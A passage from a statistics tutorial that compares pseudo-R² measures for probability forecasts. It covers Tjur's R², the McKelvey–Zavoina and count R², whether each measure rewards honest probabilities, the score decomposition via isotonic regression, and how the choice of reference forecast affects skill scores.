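For the six days, (0.40 + 0.27)/2 = 0.33. The second line shows why the Brier skill score and Tjur's R² can disagree. Spreading the forecasts out usually increases the separation, but it also increases V, which the Brier skill score subtracts. In the earlier ten-case example, the overconfident forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 raise Tjur's R² from 0.36 to 0.48, but they raise V by more than twice that increase, so the skill score falls.

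The other equation is a product:

(Tjur's R²)² = V × squared correlation

The product equation holds only if the mean forecast equals the base rate. A logistic regression meets this condition on the data it was fitted to, but usually not on new cases. Suppose the forecaster adds 0.1 to each of the six rain forecasts. Tjur's R² and the squared correlation stay at 0.33 and 0.42, because neither depends on the forecasts' overall level. Efron's R² drops to 0.36 and V rises to 0.31. The average of Efron's R² and V is still 0.33, but the square root of 0.31 × 0.42 is 0.36, so the product equation fails.

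Where both equations hold, they also give the gap between two measures that people often treat as the same:

Squared correlation − Efron's R² = (Tjur's R² − V)² / V

For the six days, the gap is 0.017. In most fitted logistic regressions, Tjur's R² is close to V and the squared difference is tiny. This probably explains why both UCLA and Allison call the two measures equivalent.

All four measures coincide if the forecasts are calibrated. Suppose that among the cases with any given forecast p, the event happened in exactly a share p of them. The errors y − p then sum to zero within each of these groups. Since p − ȳ is constant within a group, the products (y − p)(p − ȳ) also sum to zero, first within each group and then over all cases. Replacing y − ȳ with (y − p) + (p − ȳ) therefore gives

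Σ(y − ȳ)(p − ȳ) = Σ(y − p)(p − ȳ) + Σ(p − ȳ)² = Σ(p − ȳ)²

Dividing by Σ(y − ȳ)² shows that Tjur's R² equals V. The Brier skill score is then 2V − V = V, and the squared correlation is V²/V = V. If a logistic regression has the right form, its forecasts approach the true probabilities as the sample grows, so the four measures converge to the same value.

Agreement between the measures doesn't prove calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives rain probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally often, and it rains on 30%, 30% and 90% of those days, respectively. All four measures equal 0.24 because the errors cancel in the sum, even though it rained on only 30% of the days with a forecast of 0.5.

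### McKelvey and Zavoina's R²

Richard McKelvey and William Zavoina published their measure in 1975. Agresti and Tarantola (2018), in *Simple ways to interpret effects in modeling ordinal categorical data*, explain that it was first meant for a probit model with ordered categories. The idea is that a yes-or-no outcome is a crude record of an underlying continuous variable y\*, called a latent variable because nobody observes it. The model assumes that

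y\* = linear predictor + error

and that the event happens when y\* is above zero. The linear predictor is the weighted sum of the predictors. In logistic regression it equals the logarithm of the forecast odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). McKelvey and Zavoina's R² is the estimated share of the variance of y\* that comes from the linear predictor:

McKelvey–Zavoina R² = Var(linear predictor) / [Var(linear predictor) + π²/3]

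A latent variable has no natural unit, so the model fixes the error variance instead of estimating it. Logistic regression assumes that the error follows a standard logistic distribution, whose variance is π²/3, or about 3.29. A probit model assumes a standard normal error, whose variance is 1.

For its model of 200 students, UCLA reports an estimated variance of 6.840 for y\*, of which 3.290 is error. The McKelvey–Zavoina R² is therefore (6.840 − 3.290)/6.840 = 0.519, while Efron's R² for the same model is only 0.330. Most of this difference arises because the McKelvey–Zavoina R² estimates how well the predictors would explain something like the writing score itself, rather than just whether it reached 60.

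The measure does this well in simulations where such a variable exists. UCLA reports that it came closest to the R² of a linear regression on the continuous variable, and *A Modification of McFadden's R² for Binary and Ordinal Response Models* cites three studies from the 1990s in which it was a good approximation. However, the measure depends on the assumed error distribution. According to *Linear Model and Extensions*, logit and probit curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere if the logit coefficients are 1.7 times as large. This multiplies the variance of the linear predictor by 2.89, but switching from probit to logit multiplies the error variance by 3.29. If the probit version of the measure is 0.50, a logit model with almost identical forecasts has a value of about 0.47.

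A more serious problem for judging forecasts is that the McKelvey–Zavoina R² formula doesn't contain the outcomes, y, which affect the measure only by helping to determine the coefficients when the model is fitted. An analyst could then compute the measure for next year's patients before any of them had fallen ill. For the six rain forecasts, the variance of the log odds (dividing by n) is 1.62, so the measure is 1.62/(1.62 + 3.29) = 0.33 for any set of outcomes.

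### The count R²

The count R² is the share of forecasts that are correct when each is treated as a yes-or-no prediction. A forecast of 0.5 or more counts as a prediction that the event will happen, and a lower one as a prediction that it won't. The rain forecasts were correct by this rule on four days out of six, so the count R² is 0.67.

Always predicting the more common outcome can already give a high share. The adjusted version subtracts m, the number of cases with the more common outcome:

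Adjusted count R² = (number correct − m) / (n − m)

For the six days, the adjusted count R² is (4 − 3)/(6 − 3) = 0.33. For UCLA's students, the model classifies 162 of 200 correctly, so the count R² is 0.810. The log-likelihood of the null model implies that 53 students reached a score of 60 and 147 did not, so the adjusted count R² is (162 − 147)/(200 − 147) = 15/53 = 0.283. Adding a mathematics score to the model increases the number correct by six, which raises the adjusted count R² to 0.396, while Efron's R² rises only from 0.330 to 0.388.

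The count R² depends only on which side of 0.5 a forecast falls. In UCLA's example, forecasts that miss the outcome by 0.49 and 0.51 have almost the same squared error, but one counts as correct and the other as wrong. Forecasts that miss by 0.01 and 0.49 both count as correct.

This matters most for rare events, whose forecasts seldom reach 0.5. *Regression and other stories* (2026) describes a hypothetical disease that affects 1% of people. A simple model gives everyone a probability of 0.01, while a much better one identifies some people with a risk as high as 40%. Both predict "no disease" for everyone, so both are wrong 1% of the time. To put a number on the improvement, suppose that 1% of people have a risk of 40% and everyone else has a risk of about 0.6%. A model that forecasts these risks exactly has an expected Brier skill score of about 0.16. Its count R² is 0.99, the same as the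 simple model's, and its adjusted count R² is 0.

Reversing the weather, so that it rains on days 4 to 6 and stays dry on days 1 to 3, turns the six forecasts from fairly good to terrible. Here is what happens to each measure:

| Measure | Actual weather | Reversed weather |
|---|---|---|
| Efron's R² | 0.40 | −0.93 |
| Tjur's R² | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Count R² | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Adjusted count R² | 0.33 | −0.33 |
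| Squared correlation | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Variance ratio V | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| McKelvey–Zavoina R² | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The last three don't change, because squaring removes the sign of the correlation, V uses only the base rate (still 0.5), and the McKelvey–Zavoina R² doesn't use the outcomes.

### Tjur's R² and the Youden index

Medical researchers often summarize a diagnostic test with the Youden index, which is the share of sick people who test positive, plus the share of healthy people who test negative, minus 1. In 2017 Gareth Hughes claimed in *Annals of Epidemiology* that Tjur's R² equals the Youden index when a logistic regression has the test result as its only predictor. Hoessly replied in the same journal that the equality doesn't hold.

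A short calculation confirms this. The regression gives everyone who tests positive the same forecast, q₊, which is the disease rate among positives. Everyone who tests negative gets q₋, the disease rate among negatives. The mean forecast in any group of people is therefore q₋ + (q₊ − q₋) × the share who test positive. Subtracting the mean for healthy people from the mean for sick people gives

Tjur's R² = (q₊ − q₋) × Youden index

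Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 are sick, and the test is right for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. The Youden index is 0.80. Of the 180 people who test positive, 90 are sick, so q₊ is 0.50, and q₋ is 10/820 = 0.012. Tjur's R² is (q₊ − q₋) × 0.80 = 0.488 × 0.80 = 0.39. When the forecasts are q₊ and q₋, as in a logistic regression, the two measures agree only if the test is perfect or the Youden index is zero. They would always agree if the raw test results, 1 and 0, served as the forecasts.

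In *Impossibility results for equating the Youden index with average scoring rules*, Hoessly (2024) asks whether another score could restore the equality, and proves two theorems. The first is that no scoring rule, averaged over all cases, equals the Youden index in every 2×2 table. If everyone tests positive, the Youden index is zero, so the average score must also be zero when everyone's forecast is the group's disease rate. Every 2×2 table consists of two such groups, those who test positive and those who test negative, so the average score would be zero in every table, but the Youden index is not. The printed formulas swap the outcomes of two cells of the table, but both theorems hold once this is corrected.

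The second theorem concerns measures built like Tjur's R². These replace the forecast p with a continuous function of p, which may differ between sick and healthy people, and take the difference between the two group means. No such measure equals the Youden index in every table either. Swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" changes a Youden index of 0.80 to −0.80, but the logistic regression reverses the sign of its coefficient and gives every person the same forecast as before. So no statistic that uses only the forecasts and the outcomes can match the Youden index in every table. This includes all the pseudo-R²s, which Hoessly's theorems do not settle.

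## Testing whether a measure rewards honest probabilities

The test of properness for scoring rules also applies to a pseudo-R². For a population whose true risks are known, the test compares the measure's expected value when the forecasts equal those risks with its expected value when the forecasts are distorted. If a distortion raises the expected value, the measure is improper.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to a long list of measures, with the added condition that the distortion must not depend on the outcomes. Replacing every forecast with the observed outcome would beat the true risks on any sensible measure, but only because it uses information from after the forecast was made.

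Nobody knows the true risks of real patients, so the test needs an invented population whose risks are known. If distorted probabilities score better than the true ones in even one such population, the measure is improper. Passing the test in one population doesn't show that the measure is proper in general, which requires an argument like the two-line proof for the Brier score.

### Two groups with known risks

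Suppose that half of a large population has a true risk of 0.7 and the other half a true risk of 0.3. The base rate is 0.5, which the reference forecast assigns to everyone. The table shows the expected value of each measure for honest forecasts, for forecasts that are too close to 0.5, and for two sets of forecasts that are too extreme, one more so than the other.

| Measure | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.3 (honest) | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 and 0 |
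|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier skill score | 0.120 | 0.160 | 0 | −0.200 |
| McFadden's R² | 0.088 | 0.119 | −0.103 | −∞ |
| Cox–Snell R² | 0.114 | 0.152 | −0.153 | −∞ |
| Nagelkerke's R² | 0.152 | 0.202 | −0.205 | −∞ |
| Tjur's R² | 0.080 | 0.160 | 0.320 | 0.400 |
| Squared correlation | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| McKelvey–Zavoina R² | 0.048 | 0.179 | 0.595 | 1 (limit) |

The column for 0.9 and 0.1 shows how the figures arise. The two groups are mirror images, so the high-risk group is enough for the scores:

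- Brier skill score: the expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as the reference forecast's, so the skill is 0. Honest forecasts score 0.21.
- McFadden's R²: the expected log score is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.7645, against 0.6931 for the reference, and 1 − 0.7645/0.6931 = −0.103. Honest forecasts score 0.6109.
- Cox–Snell and Nagelkerke's R²: 1 − exp(2 × (0.7645 − 0.6931)) = −0.153, and dividing by the ceiling of 0.75 gives −0.205.
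- Tjur's R²: 70% of the events occur in the high-risk group, so the mean forecast is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for cases with the event and 0.34 for the rest.
- McKelvey–Zavoina R²: the log odds are ±2.197, their variance is 4.828, and 4.828/(4.828 + 3.290) = 0.595.

The first four measures are highest for the honest forecasts. Tjur's R² doubles when the forecaster exaggerates the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, even though those forecasts have no more skill than a constant forecast of 0.5. It is highest when the forecaster falsely claims certainty by forecasting 1 and 0.

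The squared correlation is the same in every column because there are only two groups, and any two distinct forecasts are a linear function of any other two. With more than two levels of risk, a nonlinear distortion would lower it, but stretching or shifting all the forecasts would not. The squared correlation therefore behaves like a score that is proper but not strictly proper. The concordance index also stays constant, at 0.70, because none of the distortions changes the order of the groups.

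The McKelvey–Zavoina R² fails the test completely because its formula doesn't contain the outcomes. The test is a little unfair to the measure, though, because McKelvey and Zavoina meant it for coefficients estimated from data, which an analyst can't scale up at will.

The infinite values in the last column also occur with real forecasts. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares four sets of solar-flare forecasts for 2016 and 2017. At least one of the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts gave a probability of 0 or 1 and was wrong, so the agency's mean log score is infinite and its McFadden's R² is minus infinity. Yet its Brier score of 0.184 is better than Trinity College Dublin's 0.193.

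### Small samples and linked outcomes

In small samples, the Cox–Snell and Nagelkerke R² slightly reward forecasts that are closer to 0.5 than the true probabilities. The Cox–Snell R² is a curved function of the mean log score, so its expected value depends on how much that score varies as well as on its average. For n independent cases and a fixed reference, the forecast that maximizes the expected Cox–Snell R² has odds equal to the true odds raised to the power n/(n + 2). If the true risk is 0.7, that forecast is 0.67 with 10 cases and 0.697 with 100. Nagelkerke's R² has the same optimum because it only divides the Cox–Snell R² by a constant. The effect is negligible with a few hundred cases, and it is the opposite of the problem with Tjur's R².

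Byrne (2016), in *A note on the use of empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, defines properness for measures computed over a whole set of forecasts and shows that the concordance index can be improper when cases are dependent. One of his examples has four possible events. The first two happen together with probability 1/2, only the third happens with probability 7/16, and only the fourth happens with probability 1/16. An honest ranking puts the first two events at the top, and its expected concordance index is 31/48. Moving the third event to the top raises the expectation to 33/48.

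The trick works because the index divides by the number of pairs, which changes with the outcomes. Byrne proves that it can't work if the cases are independent or if the number of events is fixed. The two-group population has independent cases, so dependence between outcomes can't explain the result for Tjur's R².

### Why exaggeration raises Tjur's R²

Write the two forecasts as 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d, so that d = 0.2 is honest. The forecasts miss the true risks by d − 0.2, and the expected Brier score is (d − 0.2)² + 0.21. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives the skill score:

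Brier skill score = 1.6d − 4d²

Tjur's R² = 0.8d

The Brier skill score rises until d = 0.2 and then falls, reaching zero at d = 0.4. Tjur's R² keeps rising until d = 0.5, where the forecasts are 1 and 0. They peak at different values of d because the Brier skill score equals twice Tjur's R² minus the variance ratio, V = 4d².

The same thing happens with any mixture of risks. In a large sample, a case with true risk q and forecast p adds, on average,

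p(q − ȳ) / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

to the sum whose mean over all cases is Tjur's R². This is a straight line in p. It slopes upwards if the true risk is above the base rate and downwards if it is below, so the best report is always 1 or 0. A patient with a risk of 0.51 in a population with a base rate of 0.5 should get a forecast of 1. The forecasts that maximize Tjur's R² are not really probabilities at all, but a yes-or-no classification with the base rate as its threshold.

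At a base rate of 0.5, the mean absolute error equals (1 − Tjur's R²)/2, so the model with the higher Tjur's R² always has the lower mean absolute error, and both measures favour false certainty.

A measure can penalize large errors and still not be proper. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, prove that a penalty φ(t) that depends only on the size t of the error is proper exactly when φ′(t)/t has the same value at t and at 1 − t. The squared error meets this condition because its ratio is always 2. The absolute error fails, with a ratio of 1/t, and favors reports that are too extreme. The fourth power of the error also fails, with a ratio of 4t², but favors reports that are too close to 0.5. For a true risk of 0.7, the best report under the fourth power is 0.57.

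### A simulation with a continuous range of risks

Two groups are a very simple population, and one might suspect that the result depends on it. Van Calster and colleagues used four correlated predictors and a known logistic model, which produced a continuous range of risks and a base rate of 0.304. They drew 2,000 data sets of 1,000 people and compared the true risks with ten distorted versions. Some of their average results are:

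| Forecasts | Tjur's R² | Brier skill score | McFadden's R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 0.163 | 0.162 | 0.137 |
| Log odds divided by 1.3 | 0.138 | 0.153 | 0.126 |
| Log odds doubled | 0.216 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
| Log odds raised by 0.75 | 0.182 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| One coefficient four times too large | 0.200 | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Pushed towards 0 or 1, split at the base rate | 0.320 | −0.276 | −0.391 |

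Five of the ten distorted versions have a higher Tjur's R² than the true risks, but none has a higher Brier skill score or McFadden's R². The version with the highest Tjur's R², 0.320, cuts every risk below the base rate to a tenth of its value and moves every other risk nine-tenths of the way to 1. This is close to the yes-or-no classification expected from the straight-line argument.

Tjur's R² can also reward overestimates. Raising everyone's log odds by 0.75 makes the forecasts too high, with an average of about 0.45, rather than more confident in the usual sense. Most true risks in this population are well below 0.5, and the S-shaped curve that turns log odds into probabilities is steepest at 0.5. Moving the forecasts towards the middle therefore spreads them out, which raises Tjur's R².

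Adding random noise to the forecasts left Tjur's R² at 0.163 but lowered the Brier skill score to 0.151. The noise was unrelated to the outcomes, so on average it cancelled out of the two group means that Tjur's R² compares. It doesn't cancel in the Brier skill score because that score squares each forecast's error.

### Splitting a score into three parts

The Brier skill score is 0 for the forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1, and it is also 0 for a constant forecast of 0.5. The two forecasters have different problems, though. One knows which group is at higher risk and exaggerates the difference, while the other can't tell the groups apart. A decomposition of the score shows this:

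Score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

It needs three mean scores. S is the score of the original forecasts. S_C is the score after recalibration, which replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event among the cases that received it. S_R is the score of the base rate. The parts are then:

- Miscalibration = S − S_C, the amount by which recalibration would improve the score.
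- Discrimination = S_R − S_C, the advantage of the recalibrated forecasts over the base rate.
- Uncertainty = S_R, which depends only on the outcomes.

Weather forecasters have used versions of this since the 1960s and 1970s, and it works for any proper score. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, combine the parts into a coefficient of determination:

R\* = (discrimination − miscalibration) / uncertainty

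Substituting the definitions gives R\* = (S_R − S)/S_R, so for probability forecasts R\* is the familiar skill score. It is the Brier skill score if S is the Brier score and McFadden's R² if S is the log score. The formula adds a way to separate two possible reasons for a low score.

For the Brier score, miscalibration is the mean squared distance between the forecasts and their recalibrated values, and discrimination is the mean squared distance between the recalibrated values and the base rate. In the two-group population, recalibration turns 0.9 back into 0.7 and 0.1 back into 0.3:

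| Forecasts | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Uncertainty | R\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.20 |

Exaggerating the forecasts leaves discrimination at 0.04 and increases miscalibration. Gneiting and Resin suggest taking the square root of miscalibration to return it to the scale of the forecasts. For forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1, the square root is 0.2, which is the distance between each forecast and the true risk.

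A forecaster can also game a measure of miscalibration if nothing else is checked. For example, forecasting 0.5 for everyone gives no miscalibration when the event happens half the time. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) reports a less obvious case. Resin took a published recalibration method that had looked best on a measure of calibration error, applied it to seven models that sort pictures into 100 classes, and scored each class as a yes-or-no event. Average miscalibration fell by more than 90%, but the models lost so much discrimination that the share of pictures they classified correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. Resin's averages imply that R\* fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

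### Estimating the parts with isotonic regression

In the two-group population, the frequency for each forecast is easy to find. In real data, almost every forecast may be different, and the frequency for a forecast that occurs once is either 0 or 1. The traditional solution is to sort forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, but the result can depend heavily on the number of bins. In an earlier paper also called *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) show that for 86 days of rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, the plot of observed frequencies against forecasts changed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 bins.

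Their alternative is isotonic regression, which assumes only that the event doesn't become less frequent as the forecast rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm does the fitting:

1. Sort the cases by forecast, and pool any cases with the same forecast.
2. Use the mean outcome of each group as its first estimate.
3. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, merge the two groups and take their joint mean.
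4. Repeat until no estimate is higher than the next.

The remaining groups act as bins whose boundaries depend on the data. The resulting fit is the best non-decreasing recalibration under both the Brier score and the log score.

The six rain forecasts from the previous section show the procedure at work. In order, they are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, with outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The only violation is that it rained after the forecast of 0.4 but not after 0.6. Merging those two days gives recalibrated forecasts of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the parts are:

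| | Original score | Recalibrated score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | R\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.083 | 0.067 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.40 |
| Log score | 0.457 | 0.231 | 0.226 | 0.462 | 0.693 | 0.34 |

Neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative here. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) gives the general condition that the recalibration must minimize the same score being decomposed and be flexible enough to return either the original forecasts or a constant. Because both options are available, the recalibrated forecasts can't score worse than the original forecasts or the base rate.

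With six cases, though, the estimates are unreliable. Four of the six recalibrated forecasts are 0 or 1, which is too extreme to trust for a seventh day. The method uses each outcome twice, first to recalibrate the forecasts and then to score them. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has a true miscalibration of zero, and the estimate can't go below zero, so it will be too high on average.

Estimates of miscalibration can also be too low. In an insurance example in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), the usual estimate was 0.99 when the correct value was 1.23, and a second formula, equivalent in theory, gave 1.26. Resin leaves the possible biases of the isotonic estimates for future work. This problem does not affect R\*, because S_C cancels out of it. Only the split between miscalibration and discrimination depends on the recalibration.

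### When R\* stays between 0 and 1

On new cases R\* can be negative, like any skill score. Gneiting and Resin prove that it lies between 0 and 1 in-sample under these conditions:

- The mean scores of the forecasts and of the base rate are finite, and the base rate's score is above zero. For yes-or-no outcomes, the last part means that the event happened in some cases but not in all.
- The model was fitted by minimizing the same score that R\* uses.
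- The fitting procedure could have chosen any constant forecast.

The lower limit follows from the last two conditions. If the procedure could have chosen the base rate but picked another forecast, that forecast can't score worse than the base rate on the fitting data. Gneiting and Resin stress that the condition on constant forecasts can't be relaxed, and a logistic regression without a constant term may violate it.

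An ordinary logistic regression minimizes the log score, so the theorem covers McFadden's R² but not Efron's R². A fitted model can have a negative Efron's R² on its own data, though this is rare. For example, a data set might have two million cases, half with a predictor value of 0 and an event rate of 0.1%, and half with a value of 1 and a rate of 0.2%, plus a single case with a value of 14 and no event. The regression extrapolates the trend and gives this last case an event probability of about 0.93. The squared error on that one forecast outweighs the small combined improvement on all the others, so Efron's R² drops just below zero.

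### How far the defence of Tjur's R² goes

The case for Tjur's R² assumes calibrated forecasts, for which it equals discrimination divided by uncertainty, the share of the outcome's variance that the forecasts explain. It is also easier to explain than any other measure in the table. A value of 0.16 means that forecasts averaged 16 percentage points higher for people who had the event than for people who didn't. Allison adds that, unlike the Cox–Snell R², it has an upper limit of 1.

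This is a good defence when the measure describes a logistic regression on the data used to fit it, because the analyst doesn't choose the forecasts. With group membership as the only predictor, maximum likelihood sets the forecast for each group to its event frequency, so the model can't produce 0.9 and 0.1 instead.

But the protection comes from the likelihood, not from Tjur's R². In a footnote, Allison conjectures that linear discriminant analysis, an older way of estimating the coefficients, maximizes Tjur's R². The two-group population is a counterexample. Discriminant analysis gives forecasts of about 0.72 and 0.28 and a Tjur's R² of 0.18, but larger coefficients always give a higher value, which approaches 0.40 without reaching it at any finite coefficients.

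The defence is weakest where people most need to evaluate forecasts. A model may be well calibrated at the hospital that developed it and badly calibrated at the next one. Flexible machine-learning models can be overconfident even on new cases from the same source. Such overconfidence also undermines Allison's argument for using Tjur's R² to compare a logistic regression with a classification tree. Suppose that the regression correctly forecasts probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for two equally large groups, and the tree forecasts 1 and 0 for the same groups. Tjur's R² is 0.16 for the regression and 0.40 for the tree. The Brier skill score can also compare different kinds of models, and it is 0.16 for the regression and −0.20 for the tree.

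The same weakness affects the integrated discrimination improvement, the difference in Tjur's R² between two models. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* describes it as equal to the difference in Brier scores divided by ȳ(1 − ȳ), which is right for calibrated models. But replacing the honest forecasts with 0.9 and 0.1 produces an "improvement" of 0.16 while the Brier skill score falls by 0.16. *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* (2014) reports the same problem in cancer data and in simulations, where even the model that generated the data could be "improved on" without new information.

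If the mean forecast equals the base rate, as it does here, a useful check is to divide Tjur's R² by the variance ratio V. The result is the slope of a linear regression of the outcomes on the forecasts. The slope is 1 for the honest forecasts and 0.32/0.64 = 0.5 for the exaggerated ones, because the exaggerated forecasts differ by 0.8 while the true risks differ by only 0.4. Forecasts with a slope of 1 can still be miscalibrated.

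Another option is to recalibrate the forecasts before computing the measure. After isotonic recalibration, Tjur's R² equals discrimination divided by uncertainty, and exaggerating the forecasts without changing their order can no longer raise it. For the six rain forecasts, it rises from 0.33 to 0.67, though the higher value is optimistic because the recalibration is based on only six days. The recalibrated value describes how well the forecasts could separate rainy days from dry ones, but a user who receives the original forecasts also needs to know how miscalibrated they are.

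## Choosing the reference forecast

Almost every skill score so far has compared the forecasts with the base rate of the evaluated cases. This is the usual reference, and Van Calster and colleagues use it in their formulas for the Brier skill score and the three likelihood-based measures. But a skill score can use any reference forecast, and changing the reference can affect the score more than changing the model.

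Suppose that a model has a Brier score of 0.24 on new cases, half of which had the event. Its developers fitted it to older data with a base rate of 0.3. An evaluator could choose any of these references:

| Reference forecast | Its Brier score | Model's skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of the evaluated cases, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Base rate of the fitting data, 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Group-specific base rates, 0.4 and 0.6 in two equal groups | 0.24 | 0 |
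| 50% for every case | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| An existing model | 0.23 | −0.04 |

The score of 0.29 is 0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.3². In general, a constant forecast r has a Brier score of ȳ(1 − ȳ) + (r − ȳ)², where ȳ is the base rate of the evaluated cases. This is the formula from the proof of properness, with ȳ in place of the true probability. The score is lowest when r = ȳ, so the base rate is the best constant forecast. The same is true under the log score.

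A published skill score s, measured against a reference forecast that scores a, becomes 1 − (1 − s) × a/b against a reference that scores b. For example, a skill score of 0.04 against a reference that scores 0.25 becomes 1 − 0.96 × 0.25/0.29 = 0.17 against one that scores 0.29.

### What speaks for each reference

Using the base rate of the evaluated cases as the reference forecast requires no other data, and no other constant forecast is harder to beat. The comparison is fair on the fitting data, because the model was also fitted to those outcomes. On new cases, the reference has a small advantage because its rate is calculated from outcomes that were unknown when the forecasts were made. A forecaster who gave every case the true long-run rate would have an expected Brier skill score of about −1/n, or −0.01 with 100 cases. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, warn of this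 underestimate and would ideally take the base rate from independent data. If there are none, they suggest cross-validation, which keeps the cases used to calculate the rate separate from the cases being scored. The simplest version, which leaves out one case at a time, overcorrects because it multiplies the reference's Brier score by (n/(n − 1))². The same forecaster would then have an expected skill score of about 1/n.

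A forecaster could have used the base rate of the fitting data, but that rate may be out of date. In the example, forecasting 0.5 for everyone would give a skill score of 1 − 0.25/0.29 = 0.14 against the old rate of 0.3, so most of the model's 0.17 reflects only that the event has become more common. That part of the score counts in the model's favor if the model detected the change from its predictors, but it doesn't measure how well the model distinguishes one new case from another.

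Group-specific rates are a suitable reference for forecasts made for people who already know their group. A forecast of 50% represents complete ignorance and gets the same score whatever happens, but it is too easy to beat when events are rare. If 10% of cases have the event, forecasting 10% for everyone has a Brier skill score of 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64 relative to the 50% forecast.

An existing model is the natural reference for anyone deciding whether to replace it. Gneiting and Resin call references more sophisticated than a constant "frequently advisable". Weather forecasters also use persistence, the forecast that tomorrow will be like today.

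*Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) shows why none of these references can mark the true zero of skill. A score is equitable if it gives all constant forecasts the same expected score, on the grounds that they are all equally unskilled. The paper proves that no score that averages a separate penalty for each case can be both proper and equitable. For example, if every case has a true probability of 0.3, a strictly proper score must give a constant forecast of 0.3 a better expected score than a constant forecast of 0.5, so it can't be equitable.

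The sign of a skill score can depend on which unskilled forecast serves as the reference. At a base rate of 0.5, forecasts drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 have an expected Brier score of 0.33. A model that scores 0.30 has a skill of 0.10 relative to these random forecasts, but −0.20 relative to always forecasting the base rate. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest crediting a model with skill only if it beats the best unskilled forecast, which is a constant for the Brier and log scores. This is a good argument for the usual default, the base rate of the cases being scored, because no other constant scores better on those cases.

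### Skill that comes from pooling groups

The default can still be much too generous when the cases come from different groups. Take two equally large groups with base rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and forecast each group's own rate for all its members. The forecasts can't separate cases within either group. Yet the pooled base rate is 0.5, and the results look excellent:

- Brier skill score: 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64.
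- McFadden's R²: 1 − 0.325/0.693 = 0.53.
- Concordance index: 0.90, although it is 0.50 within each group.

If each group's own rate is the reference, both skill scores are zero.

Hamill and Juras demonstrate the effect with an imaginary planet that has two small islands and completely unpredictable weather. The daily maximum temperature varies randomly around α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecasts give the probability that it will be above zero. Each forecast is the share of 100 random draws from the island's own climate that are above zero, so it contains no information about the particular day. In simulations of 40,000 days for each value of α, the pooled Brier skill score and a skill score based on the concordance index both rose steadily as α increased. When α is about 1.28, the base rates on the two islands are 0.9 and 0.1.

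Pooling also makes improvements harder to see. In the two-group example, a model that cuts the squared error within each group by a fifth has a Brier skill score of 0.20 against the group rates. Against the pooled rate, the group rates score 0.64 and the model scores only slightly higher, at 0.71.

The effect can be large with real forecasts. Hamill and Juras examined rain forecasts for the United States in January and February over 25 years, using the equitable threat score, a measure for yes-or-no forecasts on which random forecasts should score 0. When they pooled all locations, the score was about 0.415. When they sorted the locations into six classes by how often it rained and averaged the classes' scores, it was about 0.28.

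Once each group has its own reference, one way to combine the groups is to divide the model's total penalty by the references' total penalty and subtract the ratio from 1. This gives an average of the groups' skill scores in which group k has weight proportional to nₖȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ), so groups with more uncertain outcomes receive more weight. In a second experiment on the two islands, the event was a temperature above 2. At the most variable setting, it occurred on about 2% of days on one island, where the forecasts were useless, and on 26% of days on the other, where they were good. The second island then has about 89% of the weight. Hamill and Juras's alternative is to average the groups' skill scores, weighted only by the number of cases. This treats the islands equally, but a small group with few events can have an extreme skill score and distort the average.

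Hamill and Juras call the extra skill from pooling "fictitious". That is fair for islanders, who know where they live, but the difference between 0.1 and 0.9 is real information for someone who doesn't know which island a forecast is for. The same applies to a medical model that mostly reflects age. It may easily beat the overall base rate, but a doctor who knows the patient's age needs to know whether it beats the rate for that age. A simple precaution, which the paper also recommends, is to score the reference climate's own forecasts first and check that their skill is zero.

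### Why a skill score can be improper when its score is proper

Pooling changes what a skill score means, and the choice of reference can also change what a forecaster should report. In *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that skill scores built on the Brier score are improper and encourage hedging, or reporting something other than one's true belief.

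A skill score can disagree with a proper scoring rule because its denominator, the reference forecast's penalty, usually depends on the same outcomes as the model's penalty. The expected value of a ratio is not the ratio of the expected values, so reporting the probabilities you believe can minimize the expected penalty without maximizing the expected skill score. Outcomes that make the denominator small count for more, so the forecast with the highest expected skill score gives them extra probability.

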